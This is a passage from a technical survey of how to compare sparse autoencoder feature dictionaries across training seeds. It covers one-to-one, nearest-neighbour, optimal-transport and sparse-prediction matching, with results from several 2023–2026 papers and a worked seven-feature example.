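The result depends on which run one starts from. From A to B, the seven-feature example gives 0.648, the same as the best one-to-one matching. From B to A, both $b_2$ and $b_3$ have $a_2$ as their nearest neighbour, each with a cosine of 0.707, and the mean rises to (1 + 6 × 0.707)/7 = 0.749. No feature of run B has $a_7$ as its nearest neighbour, so the absence of $a_7$ from run B doesn't lower this score. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* averages the scores from the two directions, which here would give 0.698.

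A feature's nearest neighbour is at least as similar to it as its one-to-one partner, so the mean maximum cosine can't be lower than the one-to-one mean. It can be much higher. In an extreme case, a dictionary of copies of one feature would have a mean maximum cosine of 1 with any dictionary that contains that feature. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching for this reason.

Duplicates can raise one-to-one scores too if both runs contain them. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 12,288 features on the vision model CLIP. One version of their method had a one-to-one mean of 0.85, but 5,564 of its features were duplicates. Adding a penalty on similar features left only one duplicate and lowered the mean to 0.78, so the first version's higher score was at least partly an artefact of the duplicates.

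### How many features two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose use one-to-one matching in a stricter test, which several later papers have adopted. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 8 billion tokens. Every run used the same data in the same order. They then computed two matchings, one from the decoder directions and one from the encoder rows. They count a feature as *shared* if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

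By this test, two runs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two runs with dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. The Pythia pairs fell into two fairly distinct groups, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 where the two matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. With nine runs, about 35% of a run's features still had no shared counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of a counterpart in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would be left without one. Some features must therefore recur in almost every run and others in hardly any. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline much better than one that falls to zero.

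The settings of the SAE matter as much as the seed. Runs shared a smaller fraction of their features when dictionaries were larger or when TopK SAEs kept more features active per input (a larger $k$), and a larger fraction when training was longer. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly), both trained with an L1 penalty, overlapped more than TopK SAEs. The ReLU SAEs still overlapped more than the TopK SAEs at matched sparsity. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of features recur between seeds on GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose point out that those studies used smaller ReLU dictionaries.

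These results also count against absorption as the main cause of the disagreement. Absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active features per input, yet both changes made the runs more alike.

The effect of $k$ can be very large. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three seeds of a TopK SAE with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M. They call a feature stable if its nearest neighbour in each of the other two seeds has a cosine of at least 0.7. The share of stable features was 64% at $k$ = 64, 56% at $k$ = 128 and only 3.4% at $k$ = 256. Most features in the $k$ = 256 dictionary were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

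Lim and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, fed every run the same data in the same order, which they suspect makes seeds easier to match. If each run shuffled the data differently, agreement might therefore be lower than any of these figures.

To test whether unmatched features mean anything, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B write a short explanation of each feature from 40 examples, then measured how well the model could use the explanation to tell texts on which the feature was active from texts on which it was not. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Features that recurred in more seeds scored higher on average, but some that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its partner in the other run, with a cosine of only 0.10, had an explanation about characters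 embedded in longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical. They conclude that a single run probably misses a number of interpretable features.

An interpretable feature without a match may not be a real feature that the other run missed, though. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

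### A high average and a low count

Song and colleagues come to a more hopeful conclusion with a different summary of the same kind of matching. For dictionaries $A$ and $B$ with $n$ features each, their *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC) is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

The measure is the mean absolute cosine between decoder directions under the best one-to-one matching. Despite its name, it doesn't correlate codes. In the seven-feature example it is again 0.648, although $a_3$, at 0°, can now pair equally well with $b_4$, at 45°, or $b_5$, at 135°, because the two cosines have the same absolute value. The names are easy to confuse because Choi and colleagues call the mean decoder cosine "DCS" and use "MCC" for the correlation between codes.

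Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features, and on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536. For each type they tried several sparsity settings and report the one with the highest PW-MCC:

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
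| Standard (ReLU with L1 penalty) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

BatchTopK keeps $k$ active features per input on average across a batch, and P-Anneal gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to a count of active features. Song and colleagues take the highest values as evidence that high consistency is attainable. They also prove that TopK dictionaries must coincide under ideal conditions. How do these results fit with Paulo and Belrose's 42%?

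One reason is that an average and a count can differ widely for the same pair of runs. If every pair of features has a cosine of 0.8, the mean is 0.8 and all the pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. If a third of the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest fall just short of 0.7, the mean is still about 0.8, but only a third pass. Another reason is that the PW-MCC ignores the encoder rows, which Paulo and Belrose also require to match.

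That can't be the whole explanation. In one pair of Song and colleagues' TopK runs on Pythia-160M, 83% of the matched pairs had cosines above 0.58 and the mean was 0.82. This implies that more than half of the pairs were above 0.7, so these runs probably did agree better. Their dictionaries were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and came from the residual stream instead of an MLP. For the reported TopK SAE, Song and colleagues also used a small $k$ of 20, which they selected by searching for the highest PW-MCC. Smaller dictionaries and a smaller $k$ both raise the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's own experiments. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, a sixteenth as many as Paulo and Belrose, which should have lowered the overlap.

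The two papers conflict over which SAEs are most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, while Song and colleagues rank TopK first and the standard L1 type last on both models. Dead features probably explain part of the disagreement. The standard and JumpReLU dictionaries on Pythia-160M had many features that were rarely or never active, and these lower the mean.

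Tests on synthetic data, where the true directions are known, don't give a consistent ranking either. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 directions in 8 dimensions, and TopK SAEs recovered them with a mean cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard SAEs. Choi and colleagues used 768 dimensions, and with 3,072 true directions, ReLU and TopK SAEs both had a mean of 0.98. With 6,144, ReLU reached 0.97 and TopK 0.81. With 12,288, both failed, ReLU at 0.37 and TopK at 0.18. A ranking from one dictionary size may therefore not hold at another.

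In another of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs with 160 features were trained on data with only 80 true directions. The best one-to-one match with the true directions averaged 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. With spare features, runs can all recover the true directions and still differ in their remaining features. Part of the gap arises because the comparison with the true directions uses only the best 80 of the 160 learned features, while the comparison between runs has to pair all of them.

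Averages also hide differences between common and rare features. In Song and colleagues' TopK runs on Pythia-160M, the mean cosine between matched features was 0.51 for those active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those active more than about 27,000 times per million. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern, in which many unmatched features were active more often than those that recurred in every seed. If a safety-relevant feature is rare, a dictionary's average consistency may be a poor guide to whether that feature will recur.

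### What chance alone produces

With thousands of candidates to choose from, a feature will find a somewhat similar counterpart by luck. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions follows a nearly normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $F$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln F}$. The largest cosine between one direction and $F$ random ones is therefore roughly

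$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

For $F$ = 16,384 and $d$ = 768, the formula gives 0.16, but it slightly overestimates the true average, which is closer to 0.14. Dictionary size has little effect, since doubling $F$ raises the value only from 0.159 to 0.165. The number of dimensions matters much more, because with $d$ = 128 the same dictionary size gives 0.39.

The mean cosine of 0.18 between the TopK SAEs' features and the 12,288 synthetic directions above therefore means that the SAEs recovered almost nothing. In six dimensions, seven random directions have a mean maximum cosine of about 0.55 with another seven, so the 0.648 in the seven-feature example would be unremarkable as a real measurement. The example shows which features each method pairs, but its averages are not comparable with those of real dictionaries.

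Real activations don't spread evenly over their dimensions, which can make this baseline too low. If both runs' features lay in the same 100 of the 768 dimensions, the same formula would give about 0.44 for unrelated features. Lim and colleagues tried two baselines built from the learned dictionaries. For the first, they randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves the angles between its features but destroys any correspondence with the other run. After this rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

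In the second, they measured how similar features of the same dictionary are to one another and set the match threshold just high enough that 95% of these similarities fell below it. This raised the matched share for $k$ = 256 from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%, still far below the 65.7–83.5% for the two smaller values of $k$. The fixed threshold therefore does not fully explain the poor agreement at $k$ = 256.

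Comparisons with chance have also shown that two runs can both reconstruct well without agreeing on features. In 2026, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (its abstract also appeared under the title *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*) reported every stability score against a random-dictionary baseline. With too little training compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement between codes and between functions lagged behind.

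Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* followed the same process in a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the mean maximum cosine between TopK runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level. On Pythia-410M, dictionaries of several sizes ended at 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

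A multiple of chance can show whether two runs agree at all, but it is a poor way to compare agreement between models with different dimensions. Chance in the small transformer was about 0.30, so even two identical dictionaries would have reached only 3.3 times chance there. The multiples above therefore don't mean that the runs on Pythia agreed better.

Liu also found that a high score can be temporary. In runs that reset dead features during training, the mean maximum cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without resets. Someone who measured agreement only at epoch 10 would have thought the runs had nearly converged.

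Reconstruction can settle much earlier than the features, partly because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that are all multiples of a single direction $v$. One SAE can build $v$ from two features that lean away from it on opposite sides, and a second SAE can do the same with two features that lean in other directions. If each feature makes an angle of 60° with $v$, the two features of either SAE add up to exactly $v$, so both SAEs can reconstruct every activation perfectly. If the second pair leans at right angles to the first, every cosine between a feature in one SAE and a feature in the other is $\cos^2 60°$, or 0.25, well below a matching threshold of 0.7.

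An L1 penalty would discourage this arrangement because the arrangement needs two codes of 1, while a single feature along $v$ needs only one. A TopK SAE with $k$ of at least 2 does not discourage it. This may be one reason TopK SAEs agree less as $k$ grows, although the proof shows only that such dictionaries exist, not that training finds them.

### What the match threshold decides

A threshold turns a continuous measure into a yes or no. In the seven-feature example, raising it from 0.70 to 0.71 reduces the number of matched features from six to one. Real dictionaries are less sensitive to the threshold, but the choice still matters. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' explanations from 1 to 10, using 20 pairs from each range of cosines. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, 4.1 for those between 0.34 and 0.58, and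 1.7 for those below 0.11. Similar directions tend to have similar meanings, but the ratings were too coarse to show whether anything changes at 0.7. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also uses 0.7 as its default.

Codes provide an independent check on the pairs that pass. Lim and colleagues correlated the codes of stable features with those of their nearest neighbours in other seeds. The median correlation was 0.90 for $k$ = 64 and $k$ = 128, compared with at most 0.03 for the second most similar counterpart. In these runs, then, a high cosine usually identified a feature active on the same tokens. Lim and colleagues add that this doesn't show that the two features play the same causal role.

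A strict threshold can also hide how much two runs have in common. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's test but reported its two conditions separately:

| Training tokens | Both matchings give the same partner | Shared (both cosines also above 0.7) |
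|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The encoder and decoder matchings would almost never agree by chance in dictionaries this large. Two-thirds of the features in the smallest run therefore had a recognisable counterpart, but hardly any passed the threshold. The smallest run's reconstruction was already close to that of the full run.

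However, agreement on a partner doesn't guarantee that the two features have the same meaning. Ghosh and colleagues show three matched pairs from their ReLU SAEs. In the pair with middling similarity, the first feature responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code. In each of the other two pairs, the features have the same position in both dictionaries (number 2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same initial weights, so some of the agreement on partners may only reflect a shared starting point.

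The Hungarian algorithm maximises the sum of the cosines, which can leave fewer pairs above a threshold than another matching would. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, one feature of run A has cosines of 1.0 and 0.72 with two features of run B, and another has cosines of 0.72 and 0.5 with the same two. The algorithm picks the pairs with cosines of 1.0 and 0.5, because they add up to 1.5, but only one of them passes the threshold. In the other matching, both pairs have cosines of 0.72 and pass, but they add up to 1.44. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses *maximum-cardinality matching*, which finds the one-to-one matching with the most pairs above the threshold. Two studies that use the same threshold but different matching rules can therefore report different counts for the same dictionaries.

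### Splits and leftovers

A one-to-one matching cannot represent a split at any threshold. It can pair the parent feature with only one of its children, so the other children must be paired with whatever features are left. The parent may then count as matched even though its partner captures only part of what it represents, and the other children appear to have no counterpart in the first run.

Choi and colleagues compared two dictionaries trained on CLIP with different methods. A ReLU SAE had one feature for beer bottles, while the dictionary from their own method had five features with a cosine above 0.7 to it, including separate ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The split wasn't clean, since the five had cosines of about 0.5 with one another and were active on partly overlapping sets of images. One-to-one matching would pair at most one of the five with the beer-bottle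 feature and match the other four to different features, if at all. Nearest-neighbour matching from their dictionary to the SAE's would count all five as the same feature as the beer-bottle one.

Matching the leftover features produces false pairs. In Song and colleagues' TopK runs, the best matching paired a feature for mathematical markup in LaTeX with one for the start of Go and Rust code blocks. These are clearly different features, and a threshold would remove the pair, but in an average each such pair still contributes a cosine near chance level. You also can't tell from a low cosine why a feature was left over. In the seven-feature example, $a_7$ and $b_3$ are paired even though run B has nothing like $a_7$, while $a_2$ in run A already covers $b_3$.

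Defenders of one-to-one matching can reply that splits hardly matter in practice. If splits were common, many features would probably compete for the same partner, and one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching would disagree. But Paulo and Belrose found that most features had the same cosine with their one-to-one partner as with their nearest neighbour, and that both methods matched essentially the same share of features. Gerasimov and colleagues report an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of features matched by the two methods, where 1 would mean identical sets.

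This shows that the published shares don't depend much on which of the two rules a study uses, but splits could still be common, because both rules can miss the same ones. The seven-feature example contains a split, yet the two rules give the same mean and the same count when matching from A to B. The competition for $a_2$ appears only when matching from B to A.

When a feature splits into more than two children, both rules can miss the split in both directions, because an even split into three perpendicular children leaves every cosine with the parent below 0.7. For example, two runs with 1,000 features each might share 600, while another 100 features of the first run each split into three in the second, and the rest are unrelated. Both rules would match the same 600 features, for a perfect overlap of 1, even though 300 of the second run's 400 unmatched features are pieces of features the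 first run found.

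## Optimal transport: matching features in fractions

Unlike one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching, *optimal transport* can divide a feature among several partners, and it records the share that goes to each. Whether those shares reveal splits depends mostly on how much weight each feature gets before matching.

### Warehouses and soft matching

Optimal transport treats each feature of run A as a warehouse with goods to ship and each feature of run B as a warehouse with space to fill. Shipping costs more between features that are less alike. A *transport plan* is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the amount, or *mass*, shipped from feature $i$ to feature $j$. Every warehouse in A must ship all its goods, and every warehouse in B must end up exactly full. The cheapest plan shows which features correspond, and its cost measures how far apart the dictionaries are.

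Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, used this idea to compare the neurons of networks of different sizes. They describe each neuron by the vector of its responses to a shared set of inputs. For an SAE feature, that vector would hold its codes. If run A has $N_A$ features with vectors $x_i$ and run B has $N_B$ features with vectors $y_j$, the *soft matching distance* is

$$d(A, B) = \sqrt{\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|x_i - y_j\|^2}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_A}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_B}$$

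The row constraint gives every feature of run A the same mass, and the column constraint does the same for run B. When all the vectors have length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the plan with the smallest average squared distance also has the highest average cosine similarity. When the vectors are also centred, Khosla and Williams call that average the soft matching correlation score. The same calculation works with cosines between decoder directions.

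The distance is symmetric because reversing any plan from A to B gives a plan from B to A with the same cost. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, because a plan from A to B can always go through a third dictionary. Two dictionaries that are both close to a third therefore can't be far from each other.

Nearest-neighbour scores have neither property, as Khosla and Williams show with three small networks. X and Y have three units each, and no unit of X resembles any unit of Y. Z has six units, a copy of each unit in X and Y. The nearest-neighbour score is 0 between X and Y but 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z, so Z looks identical to two networks that have nothing in common. A wide dictionary's score rises in the same way, because it has more candidates to match. In soft matching, each unit of X holds a mass of 1/3, but its copy in Z has room for only 1/6. The other half of the unit's mass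 must go to units that don't resemble it, so the score between X and Z is 0.5.

### Why equal sizes bring back one-to-one matching

Suppose both dictionaries have $N$ features, each with mass $1/N$. Multiply the plan by $N$, and all its rows and columns sum to 1. According to the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every such table is a weighted average of one-to-one matchings. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = 0.7\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.3\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

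The plan's cost is the same weighted average of the costs of these matchings, so at least one matching has a cost no higher than the plan's. Dividing features therefore never lowers the minimum cost, and the Hungarian algorithm already finds an optimal matching. Runs that differ in seed nearly always have the same size, so soft matching gives them the same score as one-to-one matching and is no better suited to showing a split.

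In the seven-feature example, the score is again 0.648. The ties in that example allow some divided plans, because an average of equally good matchings is just as good. One of these plans sends half of $a_2$ to $b_2$ and half to $b_3$, as a correct detection of the split would. The other halves of $b_2$ and $b_3$ must then come from $a_7$, so the plan divides the absent feature in the same way. Only the cosines, 0.707 for $a_2$ and 0 for $a_7$, distinguish the split feature from the absent one.

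### Two features against three

When the runs have different numbers of features, the plan has to divide mass whether or not any feature has split. If run A has two features, $p$ and $q$, with a mass of 1/2 each, and run B has three features with a mass of 1/3 each, the plan must divide both $p$ and $q$ among more than one partner. In the first case below, $p$ has split into two perpendicular children and $q'$ is a copy of $q$. In the second, run B has copies of both features and an unrelated third feature, $r$.

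| Run B | Where $p$ goes | Where $q$ goes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q'$ and two children of $p$ | 1/2 to the children | 1/3 to $q'$, 1/6 to the children | 0.69 |
| $p'$, $q'$ and $r$ | 1/3 to $p'$, 1/6 to $r$ | 1/3 to $q'$, 1/6 to $r$ | 0.67 |

The scores are almost equal, even though only one pair of dictionaries contains a split. In both cases $q$ has an exact copy in run B, but a third of its mass still goes elsewhere. A divided row is therefore evidence of a split only if the similarities along it are high.

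Dead features can leave two dictionaries with different sizes even if they started out equal. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, removed dead features before applying soft matching to SAE codes. They trained pairs of small networks, differing only in their seeds, to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and then trained a TopK SAE on each network. With 16 and 32 neurons, the SAE codes scored much higher than the neurons, and with 32 their score was close to 1. With 8 neurons, the SAE score fell. Longon and colleagues suspect this is because the two networks represented few of the same features.

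Their explanation for the low neuron scores also applies to SAE features that mix several things. When a unit mixes $n$ independent features equally, its correlation with a unit for any one of them is $1/\sqrt{n}$, as with an even split. If one network groups the features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the best pairs share one feature out of two and correlate at 0.5. Soft matching lowers the score in both cases but doesn't recover the underlying features.

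### Giving features unequal masses

When two dictionaries are the same size, a plan can show a feature splitting if the parent has more mass than each child. The mass can be a feature's *firing frequency*, the share of inputs on which it is active. In the seven-feature example, $a_2$ is active on twice as many inputs as $b_2$ or $b_3$. If all the other features are active equally often, $a_2$ has a mass of 2/8, each other feature in run A has 1/8, and each feature in run B has 1/7. Neither child can receive all of $a_2$'s mass, so the best plans send between 43% and 57% of it to $b_2$ and the rest to $b_3$. The mass of $a_7$ fills the remaining gaps across run B, at a cosine of 0.

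This works when a feature splits cleanly, because the children's frequencies then add up to the parent's, but they may not in a messier split. Frequency also doesn't reflect how strong each activation is.

Suvorikova and colleagues instead use a feature's *energy*, the average of its squared code, divided by the total for its dictionary. Suppose each child has the same direction as the parent and takes over the parent's code on some of the inputs. They prove that if the comparison includes only the parent and its children, the plan must send each child exactly its share of the parent's energy. An 80/20 split then appears as 80% and 20%, which is easier to read than two code cosines of 0.89 and 0.45.

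They prove a similar result for absorption. In the earlier absorption example, the general feature sends 80% of its mass to its counterpart and 20% to the absorbing feature, so the plan shows the loss that the 0.7 threshold missed.

Both proofs leave out the rest of the dictionary, whose features compete for the same mass in practice. The assumption about directions also matters. In the seven-feature example, $a_2$ lies at 45° to each child. It best reconstructs an activation of length 1 along $e_2$ with a code of 0.707, whose square is 0.5. Since $a_2$ is active on twice as many inputs as each child, its energy only equals that of a single child. If the other features also have that energy, all the masses are equal again and the plan is no more likely to show the split than before.

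Suvorikova and colleagues tested energy weights on trained SAEs. Their smallest case used five TopK dictionaries of 64 features on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. On stories about families, one-to-one matching by codes gave an average code cosine of 0.570. With equal masses, the transport cost was 0.861, the same result in other units (2 − 2 × 0.570). Energy weights lowered the cost to 0.713, equivalent to an average cosine of 0.64, so the features with more energy agreed better. All these cosines somewhat overstate the agreement, because a quarter of the features are active on every token, so even unrelated features overlap. The average correlation, which corrects for this, was 0.476.

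In one pair, both features were most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of the first feature's mass to the second, but this filled only 54.76% of the second, so the second has about 1.8 times the energy of the first. The first may be a fragment of the second, or the two may be the same feature at different strengths. These two fractions alone can't settle which; that would require checking where the rest of the second feature's mass comes from and at what transport cost.

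In larger dictionaries, energy weights concentrate the comparison on very few features. Suvorikova and colleagues also trained SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 features on three larger models. Half of the total energy belonged to 6 to 11 features on GPT-2 and 12 to 16 on Pythia-160M, and many of the high-energy features responded to punctuation and function words. The lowest-energy features, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the transport cost. A rare feature that an auditor might care about would hardly affect the overall score, so its row of the transport plan is more informative.

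But the rows depend on the strength, $\varepsilon$, of a penalty that Suvorikova and colleagues add to make the plan unique and quicker to compute. The penalty favours spreading mass widely. When a dictionary is compared with itself, all of each feature's mass should stay with that feature. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.10, 99.8% of the mass did so on TinyStories-1M and 73–81% on GPT-2 and a larger TinyStories model, but only 28–29% on Pythia. At that setting, the penalty alone could cause most of the division in a Pythia plan.

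The fractions also change with the text. On TinyStories-1M, Suvorikova and colleagues found that 91 of 120 fractions differed significantly between stories about families and stories about animals, although the dictionaries were the same. Anyone who reports that one feature is 80% of another therefore needs to specify the data as well as $\varepsilon$.

### Leaving features unmatched

Unequal masses don't solve the problem of absent features, because $a_7$ still has to send its mass somewhere. *Partial transport* removes that obligation. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, turn the row and column sums into upper limits and fix only the total amount $s$ that the plan ships:

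$$\sum_j P_{ij} \le \frac{1}{N_A}, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} \le \frac{1}{N_B}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} = s$$

One simulation compared a reference network of 100 units with two candidates. The first contained counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 noise units, and the second had 100 units, 80 of which matched the reference. Ordinary soft matching ranked the second candidate higher, 0.415 to 0.339, because it had to match the noise units too. Partial matching ranked the first higher, 0.715 to 0.645.

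Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on image networks and brain scans, but not on SAE features. They matched units between two ResNet-18 networks with different seeds and generated the image that most strongly activates each unit. The two images in a pair were nearly identical in the best-matched tenth of pairs and clearly different in the worst-matched tenth.

The method assumes that we know $s$, the amount to ship. Kapoor and colleagues compute the transport cost for many values of $s$ and choose the point where the curve bends most sharply. In another simulation with 100 true pairs, this gave 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.53 that those pairs could carry. They warn that a smooth curve has no meaningful bend, so the procedure tends to pick a value near one end. Partial transport also does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two dictionaries can again both be close to a third but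 far from each other.

*Unbalanced transport* penalizes unmatched mass instead of fixing its amount. In a simple version, each unit left unmatched on either side adds a penalty of $\tau$, so moving a unit is worthwhile only when its transport cost is less than $2\tau$. This makes $\tau$ act much like a match threshold, since it limits how different two matched features can be.

On the seven-feature example with equal masses, a partial plan that moves 6/7 of the mass correctly leaves $a_7$ unmatched. Because $a_2$ has only enough mass to fill one of its children, the plan also leaves unmatched mass in run B equal to one whole child. This now shows that $a_7$ is absent from run B, but it still doesn't show that $a_2$ split.

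Combining the two repairs gives a better answer. Suppose $a_2$ has two units of mass and every other feature has one, the totals aren't rescaled, and only seven of run A's eight units are transported. The plan then sends one unit from $a_2$ to each child, pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ and leaves $a_7$ unmatched. The rotated group still has no unique matching, because $a_3$ can go entirely to one neighbour, entirely to the other or partly to both at the same total transport cost. Neither Suvorikova and colleagues nor Kapoor and colleagues tested this combination on trained SAEs.

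### Transport inside a single pair of features

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use transport to measure how similar two features are, rather than to match them. They represent each feature by the activation vectors on which it is most active, weighted in proportion to its codes. The *Wasserstein distance* between two features is the least movement needed to turn one weighted set of vectors into the other. They then use nearest-neighbour matching, pairing each feature with the counterpart at the smallest distance.

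The measure can give a high similarity to two features that are active on different tokens if those tokens have similar activation vectors, whereas the cosine between the features' codes would be 0. Cao and colleagues wanted to compare features from different layers of one model, whose decoder directions belong to different spaces. They bring both features into one space by looking up the activation vectors of the second feature's tokens at the first feature's layer.

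They sampled 100 pairs for each combination of layers. A language model described both features of a pair from the tokens that activate them, then judged whether the descriptions were similar. The table gives the share of pairs it judged similar, next to the best result from methods based on decoder directions or on one feature's estimated influence on another:

| Model and layers | Wasserstein distance | Best other method |
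|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 11.6% |

The advantage on Gemma is large, but the differences on GPT-2 are small given samples of 100 pairs. A second test replaced features with their matches and measured the model's prediction loss. On Gemma, the methods differed by at most about 0.0003 within each pair of layers, so this test gives little support to the ranking.

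Cao and colleagues also tested features for sums of two digits, whose meaning is visible from the sums that activate them. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced which match ranked the matches for 100 features within one layer of Gemma, and clearly preferred those from the Wasserstein distance. In a third test, the researchers grouped related features within circuits of 50 features and asked a language model to pick out members of each group. On Gemma, their groups scored 60% and groups from decoder cosines scored 52%, but on GPT-2 both scored 69%.

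None of these tests compares seeds. The distance would apply directly to two seeds because their dictionaries share one activation space. However, it would be small between two different features that split from the same parent feature and are active on neighbouring activation vectors. It also ignores decoder directions, so two features with identical codes have a distance of 0 even if they add perpendicular vectors to the reconstruction.

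## Many-to-one matching by sparse prediction

*Sparse prediction* means reconstructing a feature of one run from a few features of the other. If two or three features together can reconstruct it but no single one can, the original feature may have split. A transport plan can also divide a feature among several partners, but it doesn't show whether those partners add up to the feature.

### Rebuilding a direction from a few others

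Let $a$ be a decoder direction in run A and $b_1$ to $b_n$ all the decoder directions of run B. The *lasso*, a standard regression method, finds the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\Big\|a - \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j b_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{n} |w_j|$$

The first term is the *squared residual*, the squared length of the part of $a$ that the weighted sum misses. Since $a$ has length one, a perfect prediction gives 0 and one with no features gives 1. The second term is the L1 penalty from SAE training, applied to the weights, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features in the prediction. The penalty shrinks weights as it shrinks codes, so it makes sense to refit the weights without it once the lasso has chosen the features.

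The main alternative is a greedy search called *orthogonal matching pursuit*, which adds one feature at a time:

1. Start with the whole of $a$ as the residual.
2. Add the feature of run B whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Refit the weights of all the features chosen so far by least squares, and subtract their weighted sum from $a$ to get the new residual.
4. Stop if the residual is small enough or the number of features has reached a cap. Otherwise, return to step 2.

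In the seven-feature example, $a_2$ has a cosine of 0.707 with both $b_2$ and $b_3$. If the search takes $b_2$ first, the squared residual is 0.5. Adding $b_3$ brings it to 0, because $a_2$ is exactly $(b_2 + b_3)/\sqrt{2}$. In the other direction, the best single predictor of $b_2$ is $a_2$, and the squared residual is again 0.5. This time the remainder, $(e_2 - e_3)/2$, is perpendicular to every feature in run A, so more terms can't reduce it. The table gives the squared residuals for all the features:

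| Feature | Relation | One term | Two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ from B, $b_1$ from A | Identity | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ from B | Split | 0.5 | 0 |
| $b_2$, $b_3$ from A | Split, in reverse | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_3$ to $a_6$ from B, $b_4$ to $b_7$ from A | Rotation | 0.5 | 0 |
| $a_7$ from B | Absence | 1 | 1 |

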